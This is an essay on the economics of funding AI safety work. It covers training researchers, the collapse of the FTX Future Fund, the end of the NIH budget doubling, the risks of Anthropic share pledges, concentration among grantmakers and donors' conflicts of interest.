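Suppose a project takes 90 hours of coding and running experiments, and 10 hours of deciding what to do and checking the results. A researcher who works 1,800 hours a year can finish 18 such projects alone. If agents take over the 90 hours, she can finish 180. Her judgement becomes worth far more to an employer, but nobody needs to hire a junior colleague for the coding. If she has to spend 30 hours on each project because the agents' reports are misleading, she can finish only 60, and the field needs three times as many people like her to do the same amount of research as when each project took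 her 10 hours.

Both readings can therefore be true of different people, or of the same person at different points in her career. Getting from one to the other is difficult because researchers have mostly learned to judge experiments by running them, and a graduate who never does the 90 hours may never become good at the other 10. If employers stop hiring beginners in 2027, there could be too few experienced people in 2030. This is a good argument for training people now, while they can still learn by doing the work themselves.

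It doesn't justify training everyone, though. Twelve weeks is a short time to acquire good judgement, and even experienced people may add little at some stages. Ideas from researchers with 2.5 years' experience made no difference to the agents' success on known failures. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what they find. That leaves important work for people who can recognise failures nobody has measured yet, but probably fewer jobs fixing familiar ones.

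The shortage of judgement might also be brief. AI models did little better than chance at choosing between safety proposals in the TASTE test, but they could improve before a student who starts a doctorate today finishes it. For the next two years, the evidence supports training people who already have research or management experience and can soon check work done by other people or by AI. A funder who trains beginners is betting that human judgement will still be scarce by the time those beginners have acquired it.

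### What career changers give up

When a skill goes out of date, the person who learned it can lose more than the donor who paid for the training. Suppose a software engineer earning $180,000 a year leaves her job for a 12-week fellowship and then spends six months looking for work in AI safety. She gives up about $41,500 of pay during the fellowship, receives a $19,200 stipend, and gives up another $90,000 during the search. She loses about $112,000, less whatever she saves on rent and food, while the programme spends $43,200 on her stipend and computing.

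If she never finds a safety job, she may be able to return to engineering without lasting damage. Deming and Noray's earnings data suggest that people with technical degrees also do well in other occupations. But about 41% of technology jobs required new skills in 2019, even when they also required twelve or more years of experience, so she would have to update some of her skills. Someone who left a permanent university post or a government career might not be able to return to it.

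Unsuccessful applicants lose less time. If each of the 2,200 people who applied to the summer cohort spent ten hours on it, together they spent about twelve years of working time applying for 120 places. Some of that time was useful practice, and applicants may learn whether the work suits them.

People can reasonably accept these risks for a cause they care about, but they need to know the odds. According to Blume-Kohout and Clack, an NIH advisory group recommended that universities give prospective students better information about where earlier graduates ended up. A fellowship could do the same by tracking everyone in a cohort, including those who left the field, and publishing how long each person took to find paid work.

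## Scaling up on money that does not come

Even a well-informed career changer can't check whether her future job will be funded. AI safety lost one large donor in November 2022, less than nine months after his main fund opened. American biomedical researchers had a milder funding problem after 2003, when the government finished doubling their budget and then stopped increasing it.

### The FTX Future Fund

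The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund's target for its first year was a minimum of $100 million in grants, and that the total might reach $1 billion. The fund aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it supported AI safety, pandemic preparedness and effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers.

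The staff wanted to learn how to give away large sums quickly. They began with a three-week open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, and they funded 69 of these for $27 million. They also recruited more than 100 regrantors, outsiders who each received a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to grant as they saw fit. The fund checked the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved them within 72 hours. By June the regrantors had made 168 grants and investments worth $31 million, and the staff had made 25 of their own worth $73 million.

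That came to 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in four months. More than 80% of the money went to 41 large ones, while 119 recipients got less than $50,000 each. About $20 million, spread over 76 grants, went to work on AI. By 1 September the fund had awarded $160 million, according to Kahn.

In November FTX could not meet customers' withdrawals and went bankrupt. The Future Fund's team resigned the same week. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

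### Paid, promised and expected money

Some grantees already had their money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier that year.

Others had received only part of what Bankman-Fried's foundations had promised them. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had received the first instalment of a $5 million grant from his family foundation in February, but the foundation then put the instalments for April 2023 and April 2024 on hold. The Future Fund had also pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a research website, but the site's trustees turned the money down after making their own checks.

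To give $1 billion in its first year, the fund would have had to award another $840 million after September, but it had not promised that money to anyone. A group that hired people hoping for a share had no claim on anyone when the money didn't come.

The $160 million is the total awarded, so it doesn't show how much cash had reached grantees. This matters when estimating the damage, because a grantee who loses the second half of a grant may already have hired people based on the full amount.

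Even grants that had already been paid were not entirely safe. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes sue to recover earlier payments and distribute the money to creditors. In FTX's case, they had until November 2024 to file such claims against grantees. Most grantees who had faced no claim by then, and had not agreed to extend the deadline, were probably safe. Grantees outside the United States could be less certain, because other countries' deadlines may be longer. Someone who took a small salary grant in spring 2022 might have spent two years wondering whether she would have to pay it back.

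Some organisations returned the money they had received from FTX. The nonprofit ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that its grant morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. It set the money aside and returned it in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to repay about $27 million, all that it had received from FTX in 2022.

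ARC found the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and had other supporters who were happy to make up the shortfall. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

### How the loss spread

FTX's collapse also affected groups it had never funded. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been funding much of the same work and now expected far more funding requests. It paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism, but honoured existing grants and still made some urgent new ones.

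To decide what it could still afford, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the grants it had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. When comparing two grants, staff were to rank higher the one they would fund if they had money for only one. They sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a group's first $1 million might be much more useful than its second.

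They then divided the list into tiers and worked out how much they could spend each year to use up the available capital over 20 to 50 years. Comparing the two, they decided to fund everything as good as the top four tiers, and to fund fifth-tier grants under some conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have passed the new bar outright, and another 30% fell into the fifth tier. Its best guess was that 55% would have qualified overall. It stressed that the grants that made up the other 45% had not been bad. FTX was only one reason for the change. Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen along with Meta's share price, and more good projects were applying. It still expected its total spending in these areas to stay level or rise.

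A group could lose its grant even if it never dealt with FTX. In an invented example, one funder has $50 million a year and supports fifty groups that each need $1 million. A second funder helps start twenty more groups of the same average quality, then goes bankrupt. Seventy groups now compete for the first funder's $50 million. If it picks the best fifty, about fourteen of the original groups will lose their grants.

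The field may lose less than those fourteen groups do. If the funder can tell which groups are best, the surviving fifty are the best of seventy and should be better on average than the fifty the field started with. But the people at the other twenty have lost their jobs, and some of them may leave the field for good.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a second funder of small grantees, had received about 45% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. It raised its own bar for grants at the end of that year. If its ratings were consistent, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

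By July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had slightly less than $1 million in reserve, enough for about a month at its recent rate of spending. It put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed its new funding bar. Applications had risen from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in 2023. One person who had applied in late April emailed twice over four months before the fund apologised and replied.

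### What happened to the people

Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help. It judged applications by its usual standards and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It recommended a total of $753,162 in career-transition support for individuals but didn't publish the number of recipients. That total would have supported about fifty people at an average of $15,000 each, or about fifteen at $50,000.

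That number would not settle the matter anyway, because some recipients may have found other work in AI safety and others probably left without applying for help. The number of people who changed careers because of FTX is unknown, as is the number who had recently given up a good job to take one of its grants.

AI safety's full-time workforce almost tripled between 2022 and 2025, so FTX's collapse didn't ruin the field. Some groups that started with FTX money may be part of that growth, in which case building early did some good even though the donor disappeared. But OpenAI released ChatGPT the month FTX collapsed, and the interest it created brought new people and funders into the field. A field that lost a major donor in a quieter year might recover more slowly.

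The spread of losses also changes the earlier model of early and late building. There, if the money never came, the early builder lost only what she had spent on capacity, c. Let k be the additional loss to everyone else, including people who changed careers and groups that now face more competition. Early building then wins when

pV[(1 − L) − (1 − q)s] > (1 − p)(c + k)

With the earlier numbers and a switching loss of 0.3, the left side is 25p. If the money has an 80% chance of coming, waiting is better only if k exceeds 90, which is nine times the cost of the capacity. At 50%, k only has to exceed 15. Uncertainty about the money seemed to matter little in the original model, but it matters much more if a failed expansion does a lot of damage to other people.

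### A budget that doubled and then stopped

A funder can cause trouble even when it keeps its promises. The US government planned to double the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003, and it did. It then raised the budget by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and not at all in the next two years. The NIH had 6.6% less to spend in 2007 than in 2004 after adjusting for general inflation, and 10.9% less after adjusting for the cost of biomedical research, which rose faster.

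Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, looked at what this did to researchers. The most important NIH grant is the R01, which lets a scientist run her own laboratory. Their figures for R01s and similar grants cover the last year of the doubling and the third year after it:

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from people who had never held one | 8,377 | 9,399 |
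| Grants to them | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from previous holders | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Grants to them | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.1% | 23.6% |

The NIH awarded about a fifth fewer of these grants, but this explains only part of the fall in success rates. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, first-time applicants would have succeeded 16.5% of the time and previous holders 28.6%. The rest of the fall came from extra applications, as researchers who feared losing their laboratories sent in more proposals. By 2007 the average successful applicant for a new project had submitted about two proposals for each grant. In 2006 only 7.9% of new proposals succeeded at the first attempt, down from 17.0% in 2003.

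All this took up the time of applicants and reviewers. Freeman and Van Reenen also worried that it would make science more cautious, because researchers who badly need a grant may choose a manageable, fashionable topic over a big question.

Previous holders' chances fell proportionally slightly more than newcomers', by 33% compared with 28%, so the success rates alone don't show that newcomers suffered most. The argument about young researchers depends on postdocs, who have finished their doctorates and work on temporary contracts in other people's laboratories. They seldom appear in these figures because they rarely apply for R01s. Their number in the biological sciences grew by 18% during the doubling, while the number of senior life scientists at universities grew by 13%. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen thought that no more than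 20% to 30% of the larger number in the 2000s could expect a position in academic research.

This problem began before the doubling. The average age of a first-time R01 holder had been rising for decades, from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. The NIH did not use the extra money to fix the problem, and the people who trained during the boom entered the job market after it ended. The NIH's own laboratories cut their number of lead scientists by 9%, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter article by the same two economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

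### Why level funding can feel like a cut

Freeman and Van Reenen explained the trouble with a model that economists use for investment in factories. If K is the number of researchers in a given year, I is the number of new ones and δ is the share who leave, then

Kₜ = Iₜ + (1 − δ)Kₜ₋₁

A field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% of them each year needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If a donor wants to double the field in five years by growing it by 200 people a year, it will need 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. When growth stops the following year, it will need only 100 to replace those who leave. Openings for newcomers fall by about two thirds even though nobody has cut the budget.

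If the same field takes twenty years to double, it will recruit about 148 people in the last year of growth and 100 the year after, a fall of a third. Slow growth may also be less disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen assumed that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If the disruption from hiring rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, the twenty-year expansion causes a quarter as much disruption in total as the five-year one.

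After five years, however, the slow field has only 1,250 researchers, while the fast one has 2,000. A funder who expects extremely powerful AI by then has a good reason to accept the disruption. Freeman and Van Reenen found little evidence that the NIH's rapid growth produced a burst of discoveries, since the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories rose steadily throughout. They acknowledged that nobody knows how much research would have been done without the doubling, and that counting papers misses any improvement in quality.

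AI safety has grown much faster than the NIH did. If the field grows from 1,100 full-time workers to 1,540 in a year, and a tenth of the original workers leave, organisations will fill 550 posts. If funding then stays level, they will fill about 154 the next year. Training programmes that had expanded to supply the 550 would be far too large, and their most recent graduates would be the first to struggle to find jobs.

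### How today's money differs

Anthropic's founders and staff are the most important expected donors, and their wealth comes from a real business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out in the first half of 2026 and had $131 billion on hand. It had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so its future profits are far from certain. But a charity that accepts Anthropic shares is unlikely to learn later that the money belonged to defrauded customers.

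The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares is not legally binding, and they have not decided how much they will give in any year or to whom. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A Future Fund grantee with a signed agreement in October 2022 had a stronger written commitment than any AI safety group now has from these pledges.

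The founders also can't sell most of their shares yet. Insiders may not sell during a lockup period after the listing, and the founders agreed to one of up to 365 days from 18 November 2026. It may end sooner, after the company reports its results for the third quarter of 2027, and they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. Most other holders face a lockup of up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027 at the latest. An organisation that hires in January because it expects the founders' money may therefore have to pay the new staff for most of a year before the founders can give on a large scale.

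The end of the lockup won't necessarily bring grants. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, which are charity-run accounts that let donors give shares now, take the tax deduction and recommend grants later. Donors can't take the shares back, so this money is safer than a pledge, but the law sets no deadline for paying it out. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has no timetable either, and Anthropic owns the company that holds its shares.

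The employee scheme also magnifies the effect of each person's decision. Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. If a longer-serving employee gives $1 million less than expected, charities could receive $4 million less.

### One share price

All these gifts depend on the price of the same shares. Each of the seven founders holds about 240 million of them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, so the 80% pledge covers roughly 1.34 billion. In October Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued it at the last price that private investors had paid. Its value has changed a great deal since then:

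| Price per share | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|
| About $59, the last private price | $79 billion |
| $83, the offer price on 18 November | $112 billion |
| $97.17, the close on 19 November | $131 billion |
| $87.64, the close on 23 November | $118 billion |
| About $120, the price on 4 December | $161 billion |

The founders made no new promise in that time and withdrew none. The same applies to the other gifts. TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated that the company's fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading. Two trading days later, Canelakes repeated the calculation at the new share price and got about $144 billion. The $12 billion difference is more than six times what funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. The company's fund alone holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price,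 or $56 billion if the 5% is taken only from the shares outstanding.

So far the price has mostly gone up, so a charity could reasonably be more hopeful in December than in October. But the price could fall just as quickly before the lockups end. If it fell by half from its December level, the pledge would be worth about what it was in October, even though nobody had broken a promise.

Charities usually protect themselves by finding several donors. The head of one animal welfare group told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. But having several donors protects a charity less if they all work at Anthropic, because they would all become poorer at once if the company's shares collapsed. Donors from OpenAI might too, since investors who lose faith in one AI company often lose faith in its competitors.

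The funders who would have to step in could be short of money at the same time. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's assets had already fallen when FTX went bankrupt. Its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were also early investors in Anthropic, and last year they moved that stake into a nonprofit. A crash in AI shares could therefore reduce both the new donors' gifts and the money available to replace them.

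### Fixed costs and uncertain income

Many Future Fund grantees, like the biomedical postdocs, had long-lasting commitments that depended on income nobody had guaranteed. A group that checked Bankman-Fried carefully might have avoided his money, as Our World in Data did, but no check on a donor's honesty would have helped the postdocs. The FTX case does not show that rich donors are frauds, or that charities should refuse money from new industries.

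An organisation with $3 million a year of secure income might expect pledges to bring in another $3 million. If it hires permanent staff for the full $6 million, half its payroll depends on the pledges. If the pledges fail, it will have to find another $250,000 a month or lay off half its staff. If the donors keep their word but the shares funding their pledges halve in price, it will still be $125,000 a month short.

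The Future Fund's collapse did less harm to grantees whose other income covered their costs. ARC gave up its whole grant and carried on. ProPublica told its staff that it would pay for the work from other resources. Both were established organisations or had loyal supporters, advantages that a new group with a single grant lacks.

Some preparations also cost little if the boom never comes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households through their mobile phones, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. This year it found investment for a supply chain to provide many more phones, which it offers to recipients for about $15. Its chief executive told the Associated Press that he was cautiously optimistic but couldn't foresee the future. If donations disappoint, GiveDirectly will have more phones than it needs for a while, but it can still give them to the people it already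 serves. Unlike a training programme's surplus graduates, the phones can be stored until they are needed.

Too much caution would rule out building early. A group that hires nobody until the new donors' money is in its account will be no larger when the money arrives than it is today. If it hires sooner, someone has to bear the risk that the money never comes, and a large funder with money in hand can do so more easily than a new employee. The funder could, for instance, promise two years of salaries whatever happens to Anthropic's shares. Reserves and gradual hiring would also give staff some protection.

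Coefficient Giving already faces part of this risk. Its grants come from money it has, so its grantees are much safer than the Future Fund's were, but its plans depend partly on donors who have not yet given. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, a charity that directs money to global health, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work in future. Alexander Berger said his organisation might grow a lot because it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends".

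That could work well if the new donors start giving before the current grants run out. Redwood Research's $70 million, for example, covers two years. If Anthropic's staff and founders have given little to AI safety by 2028, many of the organisations that grew in 2026 will ask Coefficient Giving for renewals at about the same time. Coefficient Giving would then have to rank its grantees again, as it did after FTX, but with a much larger field to support.

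## When established organisations take most of the new money

If the expected donations arrive, most of the new donors will know little about AI safety, and they will find it easiest to learn about groups that already have a reputation and a funder who vouches for them. Critics of early building worry that incumbents, meaning any organisations, funders or research groups already established when new money arrives, will take most of it whether or not they would use it best.

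### How much is too much

Incumbent capture happens when established organisations take a larger share of new money than the merit of their work justifies. A large share alone doesn't show capture. Redwood Research got its $70 million after government researchers had taken up its work on AI control, and giving the same sum to people with no track record would probably achieve less.

What matters is how much good the next dollar would do at each group. Suppose an established group has $9 million a year and a new group has $1 million. Each gains value whenever its budget doubles, but the established group gains three times as much. If v is that gain and F is the budget, the value of the next dollar is proportional to

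v/F

This is about 0.33 (3/9) at the established group and 1 (1/1) at the new one. The established group is better, but the next dollar does three times as much good at the new one.

A donor with $10 million to give does the most good by making v/F equal at both groups, which means final budgets of $15 million for the established group and $5 million for the new one. To reach those budgets, she would give $6 million to the established group and $4 million to the new one. If she instead divides her money in proportion to the groups' existing budgets, the established group gets $9 million, which is $3 million too much even though it should get most of the money.

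Nobody knows v for a real organisation. Neither the size of a grant nor the quality of the group is enough to show whether capture has occurred, though people who suspect it tend to cite the first and people who deny it tend to cite the second.

### The people who choose

According to a rough estimate from March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including senior managers and people in closely related jobs. The staff column in a mid-2026 edition of Manifund's list adds up to about 110, of whom 70 work at Coefficient Giving, but it may include people who never assess a grant. If 30 to 60 people direct the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026, each is responsible for an average of between $31 million and $62 million.

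Coefficient Giving's technical safety team was already stretched that far a year ago. It made $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025, with only three grant investigators by the end of that year, according to Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*. That is about $47 million each. (The larger totals given earlier for Coefficient Giving also include security and field-building.)

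Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, still supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money. In early 2025, many AI safety organisations depended on it for roughly 80% of their budgets.

This concentration may be easing. On the mid-2026 figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money that listed funders gave in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026, because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation expect to give far more than before. Economists often describe concentration by asking how many equally large funders would produce the same pattern. If each funder's share of the total is s, the answer is

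1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The figure is about 1.9 funders in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026. The 2026 figure is based on targets and estimates, and both figures rest on the assumption that each funder decides independently.

Many new donors ask Coefficient Giving for advice. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety by October 2025 and that, across all its causes, it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, more than twice as much as the year before. A new donor who follows its recommendations adds money to the field without adding an independent judgement about where that money should go.

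### Why busy grantmakers favour names they know

A grantmaker with plenty of money and too little time will care about how much good she does per hour. This equals

value per dollar × dollars granted ÷ hours spent

Suppose a grantmaker can either renew a known group's $5 million grant in 20 hours or spend 60 hours on a $500,000 grant to a founder she has never met. The renewal moves $250,000 per hour of her time, and the new grant about $8,300. Each dollar would have to do thirty times as much good at the new group for that grant to be as good a use of her time. She could therefore turn away nearly all newcomers without being prejudiced against them.

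Coefficient Giving has partly resisted this pressure. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes three kinds of grant: proposals from outside, renewals that expand the best existing groups, and new organisations for which staff identify a gap and then recruit a founder. Muehlhauser wrote that his team had moved towards the third kind, although it takes far more staff time per dollar, because nobody was applying to fill some of the most important gaps.

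Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff. Newcomers can still get money from it, but their chances are much better if somebody there already knows them. The closure leaves unknown researchers with one fewer place to send ideas that the funder hasn't thought of.

A discussion under Muehlhauser's post shows how easily known names come to mind. The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes helps the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants, asked why Coefficient Giving needed more grantmakers when he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million. His examples included METR, Apollo Research and MATS, though he said he hadn't thought them through. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them. Muehlhauser replied that a good group may still have a funding gap because it wants other donors,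 its next project doesn't meet Coefficient's standard for funding, or nobody has had time to look at it again.

Alexander could well be right about all five. But a new donor who asks several well-informed people for quick suggestions will probably hear the same few names, and may take the repetition as confirmation.

The problem gets worse if grantmakers spend less time on each decision. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, quoted in *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, had the impression that investigations of AI safety grants were becoming less rigorous than they had been a year earlier. He warned that he might not see everything. If he is right, grantmakers will rely more on what they knew before reading an application, and they usually know more about established organisations.

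### Donors who copy one another

Donors also learn from each other's choices. Suppose twenty donors consider the same group in turn. Each forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time and can see what the earlier donors did. If the first two give, the third should give too, even if her own opinion is unfavourable, because two favourable opinions outweigh one unfavourable one. Every donor after her should reason the same way.

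If each donor has a 30% chance of liking a weak group, the group has at least a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of getting money from all twenty, because the rest copy the first two. If all the donors decided privately, a majority would back it less than 2% of the time. Copying can also keep a good group from getting money if the first two donors happen to dislike it. The support of twenty donors is therefore weaker evidence than it looks to outsiders, because only two of them used their own judgement.

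Real donors are less mechanical than this, and the larger ones investigate for themselves. But they may still reach similar opinions if they hire from the same places. Muehlhauser said his team had successfully hired several people straight out of university, and a commenter noted that all his examples had been at Harvard or Oxford.

Coefficient Giving has made AI safety grants for over a decade and sees private information about the groups it funds, so a newly rich engineer who follows its advice will probably do better than one who trusts her own first impressions. But if many donors follow the same advice, its mistakes will spread as widely as its good decisions.

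In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held a concentrated share of the field's funding and that others could correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to act on its own view that technical safety work was becoming more valuable as AI improved. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making some grants for this work in the meantime. When a funder that supplies most of the money hesitates for a year, the whole field is delayed by nearly as long.

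In the same article, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. This gap is evidence of misallocation, because it would not exist if money went wherever it did the most good. But the article was an appeal to donors, and part of the gap has nothing to do with newcomers. Some established groups turn down further money from Good Ventures because they want a mix of funders, and some policy groups need donors who share their politics or nationality.

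### What funders count as good work

An incumbent funder also influences what other people think is worth doing. Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, listed work that Coefficient Giving did not fund or only partly funded. Most agent foundations research fell below its bar. Todd thought Coefficient Giving probably gave too little to technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because it had struggled to hire people who could assess them.

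That second reason has nothing to do with merit. A colleague of Mendel's wrote that after Mendel joined the technical team, it made more and better grants for interpretability and theory, because Mendel knew more about those subjects than the colleague did. The projects had presumably been possible before, but the funder had lacked someone who could recognise a good one and argue for it.

Others think a similar gap remains. A critic who had three calls with Coefficient Giving's staff concluded that the organisation could fund work on what some researchers consider the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical background to see why it mattered. The critic added that people who talk to a funder are usually asking for money, which makes it hard for the funder to learn from them. But the grantmakers may understand the work well enough and think it unpromising.

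Applicants respond to this by changing what they propose. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compared Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He advises large donors and had sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He acknowledged that his advisory business and his own fund would gain if donors spread their money more widely, but the question is natural for any organisation that gets most of its income from one source.

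Funders sometimes improve a project by reshaping it. Mendel said the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something much larger in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. They founded a company, Theorem, and said they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. This is good evidence that newcomers can still get substantial sums from the largest funder. It also shows how much one grantmaker's interests can affect what gets built, since Mendel was already fairly excited about formal verification.

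Old, well-known organisations can also lose funding. Good Ventures stopped funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and other established groups associated with the rationalist community, the online circle in which much early thinking about AI risk took place. In AI safety, agreeing with the main funder probably protects an organisation better than age does.

### Donors with shares in an AI company

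Critics expect donors who work at Anthropic to favour work their employer likes. A March 2026 Transformer article, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, described groups that test models, do alignment research or design practical rules for companies as likely to benefit. It listed PauseAI, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among those unlikely to receive much. The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

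Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity still have a financial conflict of interest. Suppose an employee owns $10 million of shares and has pledged $8 million of them. If a pause in AI development halved the share price, she would lose $1 million of her own money and her charities would lose $4 million. Even if she cared nothing for personal wealth, she might hesitate to fund a campaign for a pause, because it could halve the money she has for other causes.

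But her donations would probably lean the same way if she owned no shares. People who think that building powerful AI is indefensible rarely take jobs at Anthropic, and those who do mostly believe that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer. Holden Karnofsky, who works there and led the development of its latest safety policy, has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Critics call this motivated reasoning, but someone who had considered the matter honestly and concluded that companies will not accept being slowed down would argue the same thing.

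Whether this would amount to capture depends on how valuable a campaign for a pause is, and people in the field disagree strongly about that. The critics' argument about balance is stronger. In a hypothetical case, advocates of a pause have $10 million in a field that spends $570 million. If their income stays the same while the field grows to $1.85 billion, their share falls from 1.8% to 0.5%. They would then have to compete for staff and public attention with groups that had tripled in size.

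Not every large donor avoids this kind of work. Jaan Tallinn, who funds most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, has listed speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI among his priorities. By the time of Transformer's article, Anthropic staff had given $401,250 to four candidates who support AI safety laws. The company had also given $20 million to a group backing such candidates, so we can't tell from these gifts whether employees would fund something it opposes.

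Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to test. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit last year, and a private foundation faces tight legal limits on paying for lobbying. Coefficient Giving's staff may also just disagree with her.

### Watchdogs and their donors

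The conflict is most serious for organisations that check AI companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy says outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees are friendly with many people in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company.

Those nonprofits have different rules about whose money they accept. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no gifts from frontier AI developers or their employees. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI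 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from those companies' staff.

METR's refusal is strong evidence against the claim that everyone will take the money, because METR is one of the groups most likely to be offered it. But the policy has limits, because a rule about direct gifts would miss indirect funding. An Anthropic employee might give to a pooled fund whose managers then make a grant to a reviewer, or she might pay for another charity's work, which frees a different donor's money for the reviewer.

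Refusing Anthropic money also makes a reviewer more dependent on the remaining funders, which in AI safety often means Coefficient Giving. METR can protect its independence from the companies and still have few funders to choose from.

Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and that Anthropic's staff would find competitive pressure hard to resist without industry-wide rules. But he mostly trusted the donors among them to keep their pledges, and he was enthusiastic about their spending money to improve their own industry, since they know more about it than about most other causes.

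### The nanotechnology programme

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative is a useful historical test because the person who did most to popularise nanotechnology got little of the money. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", protein-sized machines that could build almost any object from the molecules up. He co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote the idea, and in 1992 he described its benefits to a Senate subcommittee led by Al Gore. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, a history of how the programme won its funding, McCray (2005) placed Drexler and his allies at the front of a wave that brought government money to more conventional research.

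Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), did much of the work inside government. He organised studies of what other countries were spending, brought the agencies together and presented a plan for $500 million a year to the White House in March 1999. Supporters told Congress that the United States risked falling behind Japan and Europe, and borrowed some of Drexler's more exciting promises. Congress approved about $465 million for the first year, which raised federal spending on the field by 72%. By 2023 the total had reached about $40 billion, according to NSF's *NNI at 20 years*.

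Two features of the programme favoured established chemists and materials scientists. First, it had no research budget of its own. As the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) explains, it coordinated the spending of existing agencies, so scientists who already knew how to win grants from those agencies had a head start. Second, it defined nanotechnology largely by size, as work on anything between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Fine powders for coatings and carbon nanotubes made in bulk both qualified, although neither involved placing atoms one at a time.

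Researchers relabelled their work to fit the fashionable prefix "nano". Physics Today's *US nano thrust tilts toward technology transfer* (2013) reported that this habit had only recently slowed.

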